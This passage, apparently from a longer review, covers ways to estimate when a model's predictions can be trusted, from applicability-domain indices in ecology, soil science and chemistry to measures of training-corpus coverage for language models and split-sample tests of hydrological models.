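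Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) ran a further test with the newer cut-off in *Estimation of local training data point densities*. They used an artificial response with the same settings as in the 50-point example and drew two samples of 100 sites. One sample was spread at random over Europe. The other had ten clusters of ten sites, each cluster within 100 kilometres of a randomly chosen point. For the clustered sample, they chose the folds so that the distances between test and training sites resembled the distances from the map's squares to the sampled sites.

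| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE in cross-validation | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90.1% | 96.1% |

For the random sites, the cross-validation estimate was only half the true error of the whole map. The discrepancy came from the tenth of the map outside the area, where the error was roughly 0.3, judging from the figures. Inside the area, the true error was 0.044, slightly below the cross-validation estimate. For the clustered sites, the estimate was about right for the whole map and too high inside the area. In both cases, the error inside the area was no larger than the user would have expected.

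### Counting the neighbours

The dissimilarity index uses the distance to only the nearest training case. A square close to one isolated site can therefore have the same index as a square with dozens of similar sites around it, even though the isolated site may be atypical. Meyer and Pebesma listed this among their method's weaknesses, and Schumacher and colleagues proposed the local point density to address it. The local point density is the number of training cases whose distance from the new case, on the scale of the index, is within the cut-off. The count is zero outside the area of applicability.

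In the simulation, squares with few similar sites had larger errors than cross-validation suggested, and squares with many had much smaller errors. Schumacher and colleagues fitted curves to the cross-validation results to predict error from either the index or the count, and compared the predictions with the true errors inside the area. The index explained 57% of the variation in error for the random sites and 40% for the clustered sites, while the count explained 74% and 71%. With clustered sites, the count greatly overestimated the error in some regions, so it was not better everywhere.

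Counts of similar sites aren't comparable between models, because each model has its own cut-off. For example, a typical square had 31 similar sites in the clustered sample and 18 in the random one, yet the errors were larger with the clustered sample.

Schumacher and colleagues also mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 real survey plots. In the western Amazon the index was low, which is normally reassuring, but the counts were low too, so the predictions for a large area relied on a few plots. Nobody knows the true richness of every square, so this example can't show which measure was right, but it does show where another survey would be most useful.

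Both simulation studies probably make distance look more informative than it usually is. The artificial response followed exactly from the climate variables, so most of the errors came from gaps in the data. Real species also depend on things no one has mapped, so a model can be wrong even in places that closely resemble its training sites. According to both papers, the link between distance and error would be weaker in such cases. The artificial response was also smooth, which makes an isolated site more representative of its surroundings.

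### What the calculation depends on

The modeller has to know which inputs matter and have values for them. If paving is not an input, a storm over the half-paved valley could have an index near 0.

The calculation also requires the inputs of every training case, though not the measured outcomes, so someone who has only the finished map can't calculate the index. Researchers with the training inputs can calculate it before fitting a model, using either equal weights, as the CAST manual explains, or weights from experts. Meyer and Pebesma suggest doing this to decide where to take samples.

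The method is useful only if the distances are meaningful. Replacing rainfall by its logarithm makes no difference to a random forest, because its trees only split values at thresholds. But it changes all the distances, and could move a square from inside the area to outside. CAST offers two kinds of distance, and according to its manual, only the straight-line kind has been tested.

In chemistry, the choice of representation can matter even more. Chemists often describe a molecule by a "fingerprint", a list of its structural fragments that can be drawn up in many ways. *Provenance-Associated Confounding in Cross-Collection Comparisons of Urease Inhibitors* reports that, at the same similarity threshold, 1.2% of a library of 4,431 compounds lay outside a model's domain with one kind of fingerprint and 97% with another. Changing the threshold mattered far less. Small distances can also mislead.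 *Beyond Heuristics* mentions "activity cliffs", where a model badly predicts a compound well within its training domain because a small change in structure causes a large change in effect.

Finally, the reliability of the cut-off depends on the cross-validation used to set it. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the South American plots, which are clustered. With random folds, nearly every test plot has a training plot close by, while much of the continent is far from any plot. The test then measures how well the model reproduces its own data. Researchers disagree about the best way to choose the folds, but the test should be at least about as hard as the real task. Schumacher and colleagues warn that random folds on clustered data make the cut-off so small that large parts of the map fall outside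 the area of applicability.

### A failure with African soils

Hateffard, Steinbuch and Heuvelink (2024), in *Evaluating the extrapolation potential of random forest digital soil mapping*, tested the index on real measurements and found that it hardly tracked error. Using topsoil data from Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Burkina Faso, they fitted random forests to the clay content, organic carbon and pH of one country, or of three countries together, and predicted the values in another. They had measurements there too, so they could check the predictions without simulating the true values.

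They scored each prediction by its model efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average of the measurements in the new country. Most scores were negative or close to zero. With the sign of the index reversed, so that higher values mean greater similarity, a working index should have correlated positively with efficiency. The correlations were 0.25 for clay, −0.09 for carbon and −0.02 for pH. A simpler method, using an atlas to compare how much of each soil type the countries had, gave correlations of 0.50, 0.36 and 0.33.

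Predictions of Nigerian carbon show the problem. With Kenyan data alone, the average index in Nigeria was 2.57 and the efficiency was 0.24. Adding data from Ethiopia and Burkina Faso lowered the index to 0.49, which suggests much better coverage, but the efficiency fell to 0.03.

This may be partly because the relationship between environment and soil differs between countries. The model fitted to Ethiopian data overestimated Nigerian carbon by an average of 11.5 grams per kilogram, which accounts for most of its RMSE of 13.6. Ethiopian samples averaged 24.4 grams per kilogram and Nigerian samples 9.7. If Nigerian soils contain less carbon than Ethiopian soils in similar climate and terrain, the distance between inputs can't show this. The data also came from different surveys and laboratories, often using different methods, which Hateffard and colleagues think may have added to such errors.

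The study covers only 16 transfers between countries, and it compares national averages, which can hide a relationship that holds from square to square. It didn't test the cut-off. Many of the models were also mediocre in the country they were trained on, with cross-validated efficiencies for clay between 0.18 and 0.57. Meyer and Pebesma expected a weaker link in this situation.

The choice of error measure matters too. The Ethiopian model had a larger RMSE for carbon in Kenya (18.2) than in Nigeria (13.6), although Kenya had the lower index. But carbon varies much more in Kenya. Efficiency, which accounts for this variation, was higher in Kenya (0.11) than in Nigeria (−1.92), as the index would suggest.

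Even so, people want such an index for uses like moving a model to another country. In that case, a low value did not guarantee good predictions.

### When to trust a model's own error bars

Many models estimate their own uncertainty, but with random forests this estimate often doesn't grow as a case gets further from the data. Beyond the edge of the data, each tree keeps predicting the value it learned at the edge, so the spread of the trees' predictions stays about the same. In the 50-point simulation, Meyer and Pebesma found that the spread among 500 trees formed a very different pattern on the map from the true errors.

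Chemists can adjust a model's uncertainty estimates to match its errors on compounds set aside for calibration. One method, conformal prediction, gives a range for each compound's value. If the user asks for 68% ranges, about 68% of them should contain the measured value, provided the new compounds come from the same distribution as the old ones. In drug and pesticide research they often don't, because chemists keep moving to new kinds of molecules.

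Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, asked whether a nearest-neighbour check could identify the compounds whose ranges are unreliable. For each new compound, they calculated the average distance to its three nearest training compounds and compared it with the same average for the training compounds. They placed the new compound outside the domain if fewer than about 5% of training compounds would be expected to have an average that large.

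They tried this on 21 public sets of measured biological activity, from which they held back whole clusters of similar molecules. In about three quarters of cases, the ranges contained the measured value less often outside the domain than inside. Even inside the domain, the ranges didn't reach the 68% target on any of the sets, though they came close on several. They also used about 22,000 measurements of how compounds divide between oil and water, supplied by the agrochemical company Syngenta, and predicted each new batch from the earlier ones. The ranges reached the target inside the domain in two of the four batches and came close in another, but they never reached it outside the domain.

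Outside the domain, the models' prediction ranges often didn't widen enough to reflect their larger errors. This is a separate finding from predictions getting worse far from the data, because inaccurate predictions can still have reliable ranges if those ranges are wide enough.

The statistical support is modest. After correction for the many comparisons, the difference in how often the ranges were right was significant in only one of the four Syngenta batches and in none of the public sets. Hosni and colleagues also tested models that classify compounds as active or inactive and give a probability for each, with more mixed results. In one group of toxicity data, only 4 to 20 compounds in each test set fell outside the domain, too few to establish much.

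Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in tests that mostly involved predicting properties of materials. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, they measured how densely the training data surround each new case, which takes account of more than the nearest neighbour. They tested random forests and three other kinds of model. Cases in sparse regions generally had larger errors and less accurate uncertainty estimates.

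*Confidently Uncertain* describes a counterexample, a model of how long chemicals last in soil that has no similarity check. The model's estimates drift towards the average for kinds of compound that are rare in its training data, but the researchers found that its stated uncertainties remained trustworthy. They left out the similarity check because they thought it would be harder to interpret and add little. That seems reasonable if the uncertainties hold up on unfamiliar compounds, which one can check by testing them separately on cases near the training data and far from it.

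## Measuring how well a language model's training text covers a question

Questions to a language model have no agreed input variables, but researchers with the training corpus can still estimate how much of it bears on a given question. Some count the documents or phrases that match the question. Others turn texts into embeddings and measure distance or density among them, much as ecologists do with survey sites. Both approaches require the corpus, which few developers release, so most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models.

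### Counting documents that name both entities

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. To do this, they ran 2.1 terabytes of text through a program that recognises people, places and other named things, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

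The counts tracked accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best where the count was lowest, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

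The count is a crude measure of coverage. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and the remaining 40% were no help.

A bigger problem for users is that they need the right answer to do the count. Someone who doesn't know where Dante was born can't look for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They could count the documents that mention Dante, which Kandpal and colleagues also tried. But this simpler count no longer correlated with accuracy on questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both entities, and a warning would be most useful on those questions.

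### Do newer models still fail on rare facts?

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the best models had stored nearly all the facts but still had trouble recalling the rarer ones.

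To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

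GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly 25% to 33%. With reasoning, they failed on 11% to 12%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how this depends on the popularity of the Wikipedia page:

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
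| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

These models still make more errors on rare facts, but most of their errors are on facts they have learned and fail to produce. Even a perfect measure of what the corpus contains would not detect these errors.

The gap between storing and recalling might look smaller under different criteria, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed on all four questions. The study's rare facts also come from unpopular Wikipedia pages, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a source, so the results provide little evidence about facts as obscure as the highest flow at a small river gauge.

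Smaller models still have trouble storing facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23% of the facts, and the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85%. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, were also less accurate for rarely mentioned people. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), says that a fact's expected influence on training is proportional to how often it appears. For a rare fact, a model can often score better in training by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the right name.

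How often the entities named in a question appear in the training text gives some information about whether the model will answer correctly. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data, on 1,000 questions that each require combining several facts. The model got about 12% right when the entities in the question appeared in the corpus 50 times or less on average, and about 25% right when they appeared more often. Accuracy did not keep rising with frequency above 50, even for entities that appeared more than 5,000 times.

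### Density around planted questions

Many questions contain no named entity to count. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, instead estimated how densely the training texts surround a question in embedding space. The density at a question q is

density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K(x, q)

where the sum runs over all n training texts x, and K is a function that is large when x is close to q and shrinks with distance. This is a smoothed version of counting the neighbours within a cut-off.

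In their first experiment, they deliberately created dense spots in the training data. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, and paraphrased each three times. They then mixed different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies into about 100,000 training examples and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on each mixture. Accuracy on the planted questions rose with the number of copies. Density, which they calculated without looking at the model's answers, reliably predicted the improvement.

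This shows that the measurement can work, but under very favourable conditions, because the density only had to detect near-duplicates of the test question. In the river example, this would be like adding the day of the flood to the record and then finding that the model predicts that flood well.

For the second experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used an ordinary corpus with nothing planted in it. They cut the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, into 3.5 billion pieces of about 50 words. They then measured the perplexity of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. Since adding up 3.5 billion terms for every question was impractical, they estimated density from the 1,000 nearest pieces and a random sample of 10,000 others.

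For texts taken from the Pile itself, the two parts of the estimate gave opposite results. Perplexity was slightly lower where the nearest pieces were denser, as one would expect, but if anything slightly higher where the random pieces were denser.

The researchers suggest that a text fairly close to a random selection of other texts may not be close to anything in particular. Day B in the six-day river record, for example, was exactly at the centre of the data but in a gap between two clusters. The formula does not solve this problem, because it weights the nearest pieces by their share of the corpus, 1,000 in 3.5 billion. The density of the nearest pieces would have to be about 3.5 million times that of the random pieces to count equally. In practice the random part far outweighed the local part, so the researchers reported the two separately.

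For MMLU questions that had not been planted in the training text, density had no detectable effect on how well Pythia predicted the question's wording. Pythia did predict the correct answers slightly better as density rose. That result is closer to what a user wants to know, but a model can predict the correct answer slightly better and still choose a wrong one.

### Similar text, different difficulty

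*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) examines whether models do better on tasks that resemble their training data. Pythia first had to classify posts in several languages as coming from an online forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It did best in English, the main language of its training data, the Pile, and worse on translations less similar to the Pile. Accuracy tended to fall gradually as the researchers translated more of each post.

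The pattern disappeared in a comparison across different tasks. The comparison covered the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult problems, and used three models and six measures of similarity. Some measures compared vocabulary, some compared embeddings, and others were based on how well a model predicted the text. None of the 30 correlations between similarity and performance was significant after correction for the number of tests.

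That test was strict and could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even the strongest correlation, −0.67 between vocabulary difference and one model's score, didn't pass, though it was in the expected direction. But Yauney and colleagues also compared questions within each task, where difficulty varies less. The questions Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to their nearest document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong.

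No two of the similarity measures were significantly correlated across the tasks, so whether a task counts as close to the corpus depends on which measure is used. Chemists have the same problem with molecular fingerprints. Ecologists can use the dissimilarity index, which weights each variable by its importance to the model, but the text embeddings had no such weights.

In a variation on the forum task, the researchers kept the same kind of posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Similarity measures can fail this way because they respond to what a text is about, which has almost nothing to do with when it was posted.

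Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved a link. The tasks may all have been so similar to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter, and the models they tested had at most about 7 billion parameters.

### Counting phrases in 1.3 trillion tokens

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether coverage can help detect wrong answers. They used the RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and the models' training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each question, they counted how often its phrases of one to five tokens appear in the corpus. They also counted how often the model's whole answer and the shorter phrases within it appear there.

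The measure was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On two sets of general knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the counts for the question's phrases reached about 0.6. The probabilities the model gave to its answer's tokens did consistently better. On a third set, CoQA, where the answer comes from a supplied passage, the counts for the question's phrases didn't help. The frequency of the answer helped there when only an exact match with the reference answer counted as correct.

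One of their examples suggests why the signal is so weak. The question is "Published on Feb 21, 1848, which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto?" The phrase "Published on Feb" raises the question's average count because it appears about 12,800 times in the corpus, but it has nothing to do with Marx or Engels. Many common phrases in questions are similarly unrelated to the answer.

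Adding the counts to the token probabilities helped a little. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a simple decision tree correctly classified 77.3% of TriviaQA answers as right or wrong using the probabilities alone, and 78.1% using both. On CoQA, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 72.8%. The gain on NQ-Open looked larger, from 64% for the best method without counts to 73% with them, but results there varied by many percentage points between runs.

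Some of the errors the counts detected on NQ-Open were formatting faults. The model sometimes wrote "Q:", the marker for a new question, instead of an answer. Because this string has a characteristic frequency in the corpus, one branch of a decision tree caught 57 wrong outputs. A much simpler filter could catch such outputs without searching a trillion tokens.

Corpus statistics predict which words a model will write far better than they predict whether its answers are accurate. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied models with up to 12 billion parameters at many stages of training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences: a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar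 its meaning is to its context. Accuracy is harder to predict because it often depends on a single word, such as a name or a year. Several candidates can fit the sentence about equally well, and the true one need not score highest on these measures.

### Wrong text and scattered support

Even a precise count of relevant documents would measure how much has been written, which can differ from how much evidence there is. Many web pages repeat that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A model trained on them covers the topic well but could still give the wrong answer. The OECD's toxicity models have the same problem if the laboratory measurements behind them are wrong, but regulators can inspect a table of measurements, while nobody can check trillions of tokens for errors.

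The support for an answer can also be spread over several documents. Min and colleagues give the example "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" One page may name the director, Xawery Żuławski, and another may say that his mother is Małgorzata Braunek. If no document mentions both Braunek and the film, counting the documents that mention both would give zero for a correct and fully supported answer.

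Their method avoids this problem by checking one link at a time. As the model writes, a small program extracts each claimed relationship, such as "director: mother", and counts how often the two names appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus. If they never do, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. In this example, the model first gave the mother's name as "Anna Żuławski". That name never appeared near the director's, so the system searched again and found Braunek.

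Unlike Kandpal and colleagues' count, this check uses the model's answer, so a user doesn't have to know the right one. To see what the check misses, Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from questions the model had answered wrongly. The check flagged 52% of them on one question set and 47% on the other. In most of the cases it missed, the two names appeared together but in a different relationship. For instance, it would not flag a sentence that named one of a film's actors as its director.

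The researchers then added a stricter rule that also required the corpus to contain the two names and the relationship as one exact phrase. This raised detection to 81% and 77%, but the number of searches rose by 39% to 51%. Since they examined only questions with wrong answers, these percentages don't show how often either rule flags a true sentence. The stricter rule probably does so often, because a true statement can be worded in many ways. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token phrases in the NQ-Open questions appear nowhere in their corpus, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him".

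### Searching the corpus for a model's own words

These counts are possible because of infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, and similar tools. It stores a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the sentence "the river rose and the river fell", the list is:

1. and the river fell
2. fell
3. river fell
4. river rose and the river fell
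5. rose and the river fell
6. the river fell
7. the river rose and the river fell

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so "the river" takes up lines 6 and 7 and its count is 2. To find those lines, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. In a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps. The main drawback is the storage required. According to Min and colleagues, the full index for a corpus of about 4 trillion tokens needs some 28 terabytes of disk space.

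Searching for a phrase that is missing from the corpus still shows how much of its beginning appears there. "The river rises" would belong between lines 6 and 7, and comparing it with those two lines shows that the corpus contains "the river" but not the whole phrase. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to trace answers from OLMo models to their training data. The program starts a search at every token of an answer and finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps those made up of the least common tokens, about 23 passages for a typical answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

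A match proves that the model's developers trained it on that string of words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool can show pages that contain the same words, but the user has to read those pages and judge whether they are reliable. Another language model rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the first five.

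Matches can also come from parts of an answer that matter little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgments of an OLMo model and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. OLMoTrace's display can mislead too, because it joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage that may not appear anywhere in the corpus (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026). If one document contains "the dam failed in" and another contains "failed in 1975", the tool could highlight "the dam failed in 1975" even if no document contains that phrase.

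The absence of a match is even harder to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that, except in very short snippets, OLMoTrace could not find the original code after its variables were renamed. An exact search can also miss a paraphrased fact, and a sum or a valid inference may have no original to find.

### What outsiders can learn about a closed corpus

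The training text of most leading models is secret, so nobody outside the company can run these searches. One workaround is to search a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each quiz question in five corpora and found that the rankings by count were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Min and colleagues used OLMo's corpus to decide when GPT-5-chat should search Wikipedia. GPT-5-chat then got 59.7% of their multi-step questions right, compared with 50.1% with no search and 51.0% with one search for every question.

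The substitute is probably good enough to separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but it is much less convincing for facts that appear on only a page or two, since one company may have collected a page that another missed. Kandpal and colleagues' correlations can't settle this because most of their quiz questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and they discarded questions that had none.

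Companies' own disclosures don't supply the missing information about training data. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the subjects they disclosed least about.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% of domains. Such a list might show that a company had collected text from a national weather service. It would probably omit a small river agency, and even if it included one, readers could not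 tell whether the table of peak flows was in the corpus.

### Domain checks for a fixed collection of documents

Measuring coverage is much easier when a chatbot is supposed to answer from a fixed set of documents, such as a health service's advice on vaccines. The operator has all the documents and can compare each question with them before the model answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested several such checks on 16 subject areas.

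One simple check rejects an incoming question if its embedding is too far from those of the three nearest questions known to belong to the domain. Hosni and colleagues used a similar check for chemical compounds.

The researchers' own method first reduces the embedding from 768 numbers to a few that describe the main differences among the documents, choosing those that best separate sample questions inside the domain from samples outside it. It then draws a small ball around the new question and classifies it the same way as most of the sample questions in the ball. If the ball contains no sample questions, the new question counts as out of domain.

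The table gives the share of questions that each method classified correctly.

| Domain | Source of the outside questions | Three nearest questions | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | other subjects | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Substance use | other subjects | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| StackExchange forums | other subjects | 95.8% | 91.3% |
| MS MARCO web searches | other subjects | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| COVID-19 vaccines | written by a language model | 74.3% | 93.7% |
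| Substance use | written by a language model | 77.1% | 87.0% |
| COVID-19 vaccines | real attack from 4chan | 70.6% | 76.1% |

Both methods work well when the outside questions come from other subjects, but those are easy to detect. The last row is a more realistic test. Users of the web forum 4chan had flooded a vaccine chatbot with hostile messages, and the researchers labelled 201 of them by hand according to whether the chatbot's documents could answer them. Even the ball method's 76% may overstate how well it works. Most of the messages were out of domain, so a method could score fairly well by rejecting nearly everything, and the researchers report that most test questions fell outside the learned boundaries.

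The researchers compared another of their classifiers with GPT-4o in a full chatbot, asking GPT-4o to judge whether each question belonged. The classifier correctly accepted 134 of 150 vaccine questions but rejected only 48 of 150 messages from 4chan, while GPT-4o accepted 126 and rejected 89. Some of the 4chan messages the classifier accepted may have been reasonable to accept, because the researchers had found answerable questions in that data. The classifier took about 26 millionths of a second per question, compared with about 3 seconds for GPT-4o.

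Human raters then scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. They rated replies to questions outside the domain as less relevant, with an average of 4.37 compared with 4.71 inside it, but correctness did not differ significantly (4.38 and 4.43). The similar correctness scores are not very surprising, since the model that writes the replies can also draw on its own training.

The study provides much less evidence about questions that are on topic but that the documents don't answer. Suppose a river agency's collection holds flow records for 40 gauges and a user asks about a 41st. In embedding space, the question will probably be very close to questions about the other 40, so a distance check would not flag it. The system would have to check whether the retrieved records name that gauge.

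## Tests on withheld places, periods and facts

Testing a model on withheld data can show how wrong its answers will be, whereas a case's distance from the training data can show only that the case is unusual. The test's result depends heavily on which measurements the modeller withholds. If a hydrologist withholds every tenth day of a river's record, each withheld day will closely resemble the days around it, so a good score will be weak evidence that the model can predict a drought or a record flood.

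### Klemeš's four tests

In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) matched the test to the difficulty of the task. Filling a gap in a river's record is much easier than predicting the flow of an unmeasured river in a drier climate, so a model used only to fill gaps needs a less demanding test.

| Test | Fit the model on | Test it on | Use that a pass could support |
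|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | one period | another period on the same river | the same river in a similar climate |
| Proxy-basin | one river | a neighbouring river | a similar river without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | dry years, for example | wet years on the same river | the same river in a changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | dry years on one river | wet years on a neighbouring river | a river without a gauge in a changed climate |

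The test should also involve a change in the same direction as the intended use, as Guilpart, Espanmanesh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Combining split-sample testing and hidden Markov modelling*. If the climate is getting drier, the modeller should fit the model on wet years and test it on dry ones. They worked on the Senegal River, where a wet spell from the 1950s to the 1970s gave way to a dry one that lasted into the 1990s, but many rivers have had no such contrast.

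Klemeš also meant the scheme to cover changes in land use. If a river's record ends before a town paves over half the valley, no split of that record can test how well the model predicts the effects of paving. The modeller needs measurements from a valley where the paving has already happened.

Passing every test is necessary but not sufficient for relying on the model. Klemeš calls the tests' power "rather modest" because they measure only how well the output agrees with observations. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) write in *Technical Note* that past swings in climate may be far smaller than the changes hydrologists expect, which limits what a differential test can reveal.

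A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Nicolle and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was hard to tell whether a model failed a differential test because of its equations or because of the method used to fit its parameters. The same equations might have passed if a better method had been used to fit them.

The differential test isn't always much harder than the split-sample test. In *Crash tests for hydrological models*, Andréassian and colleagues (2009) ran one model through all four tests on 600 French catchments (a catchment is the land that drains to a gauge). The typical efficiency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 in the split-sample test and 0.79 in the differential test. It was 0.55 when the model moved to another catchment and 0.54 when both the place and the climate changed. A change of place therefore lowered the model's efficiency far more than a change of climate,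 though the small effect of climate may only mean that the French periods didn't differ much. An earlier study of three models in Zimbabwe, *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, also found no large difference between the split-sample and differential tests on a single river, according to Nicolle and colleagues.

### Every pair of decades on 216 rivers

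A modeller setting up a differential test has to decide in advance which feature of the climate matters and choose two or three periods that differ in it. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, avoided this choice by testing every possible pair of periods and looking for patterns afterwards. They used 216 catchments in south-east Australia, where rainfall varies a lot, and most of the records ran from 1974 to 2006.

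They fitted each of three rainfall-runoff models to every ten-year period in a catchment's record, moving the start forward a year at a time. Then they ran the fitted model on every other ten-year period that didn't overlap it. For each model, this produced an average of 125 tests per catchment, with a maximum of 156, and about 27,000 tests in total.

Raw errors would have been misleading here, because wet decades have bigger flows and therefore bigger errors. Coron and colleagues instead calculated

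loss = (error with parameters from the other decade ÷ error with parameters fitted to the test decade itself) − 1

A loss of 0.2 means that the error was 20% larger with parameters from another decade than with parameters fitted to the same decade. Both errors are measured on the same days, so the effects of river size and the decade's wetness largely cancel out.

The median loss was 18% to 20% even between decades with similar rainfall. When the fitting decade was 15% wetter than the test decade, it rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. The loss was smaller when the fitting decade was the drier one. Temperature differences had no comparable effect, probably because water, not heat, limits evaporation in this region. The result might be different in a cold, wet country.

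Models fitted to wetter decades also overestimated the average flow in drier ones, and models fitted to drier decades underestimated it in wetter ones. When rainfall differed by 10% to 20%, the estimated total volume was typically off by about 20%. A water company that plans for a dry future using a model fitted to a wet past would therefore tend to expect more water than it will get.

The averages hide large differences between rivers. On the Rose River, the loss stayed about the same whatever the change in rainfall. On Pranjip Creek, the wetter the fitting period, the higher the simulated flows, with few exceptions. Coron and colleagues couldn't find what made a catchment behave like one or the other, although the worst cases tended to be catchments where little of the rain reaches the river. A modeller therefore can't assume that a new river will behave like the Rose.

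This much refitting is practical for a model with four to seven parameters. For models that take experts weeks to set up, Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs only one run over at least 20 years. The modeller calculates the error in each year's total flow and checks whether it rises or falls with that year's rain or temperature. On 21 French catchments, the trends were very similar to those from the full set of paired tests. The weakness is that the model was fitted to the same years it is tested on. Nicolle and colleagues reply that in a long record each single year has little influence on the fit. That is reasonable for a model with four parameters, but much less so for a language model with billions.

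### Why random splits flatter a map

If one square kilometre of forest has very large trees, the next one probably does too. A random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data, so a model can score well just by relying on similar data from nearby. Roberts and colleagues (2017) warned that ecologists regularly ignored this kind of structure in cross-validation and seriously underestimated their errors as a result.

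Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the effect can be. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, then fitted a random forest to estimate the mass of the trees from satellite images, climate and terrain. They tested it with ordinary cross-validation, leaving out a random tenth of the data at a time, and again by dividing the squares into 44 clusters and leaving out one cluster at a time.

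| | Share of variation explained (R²) | Error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths left out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters left out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

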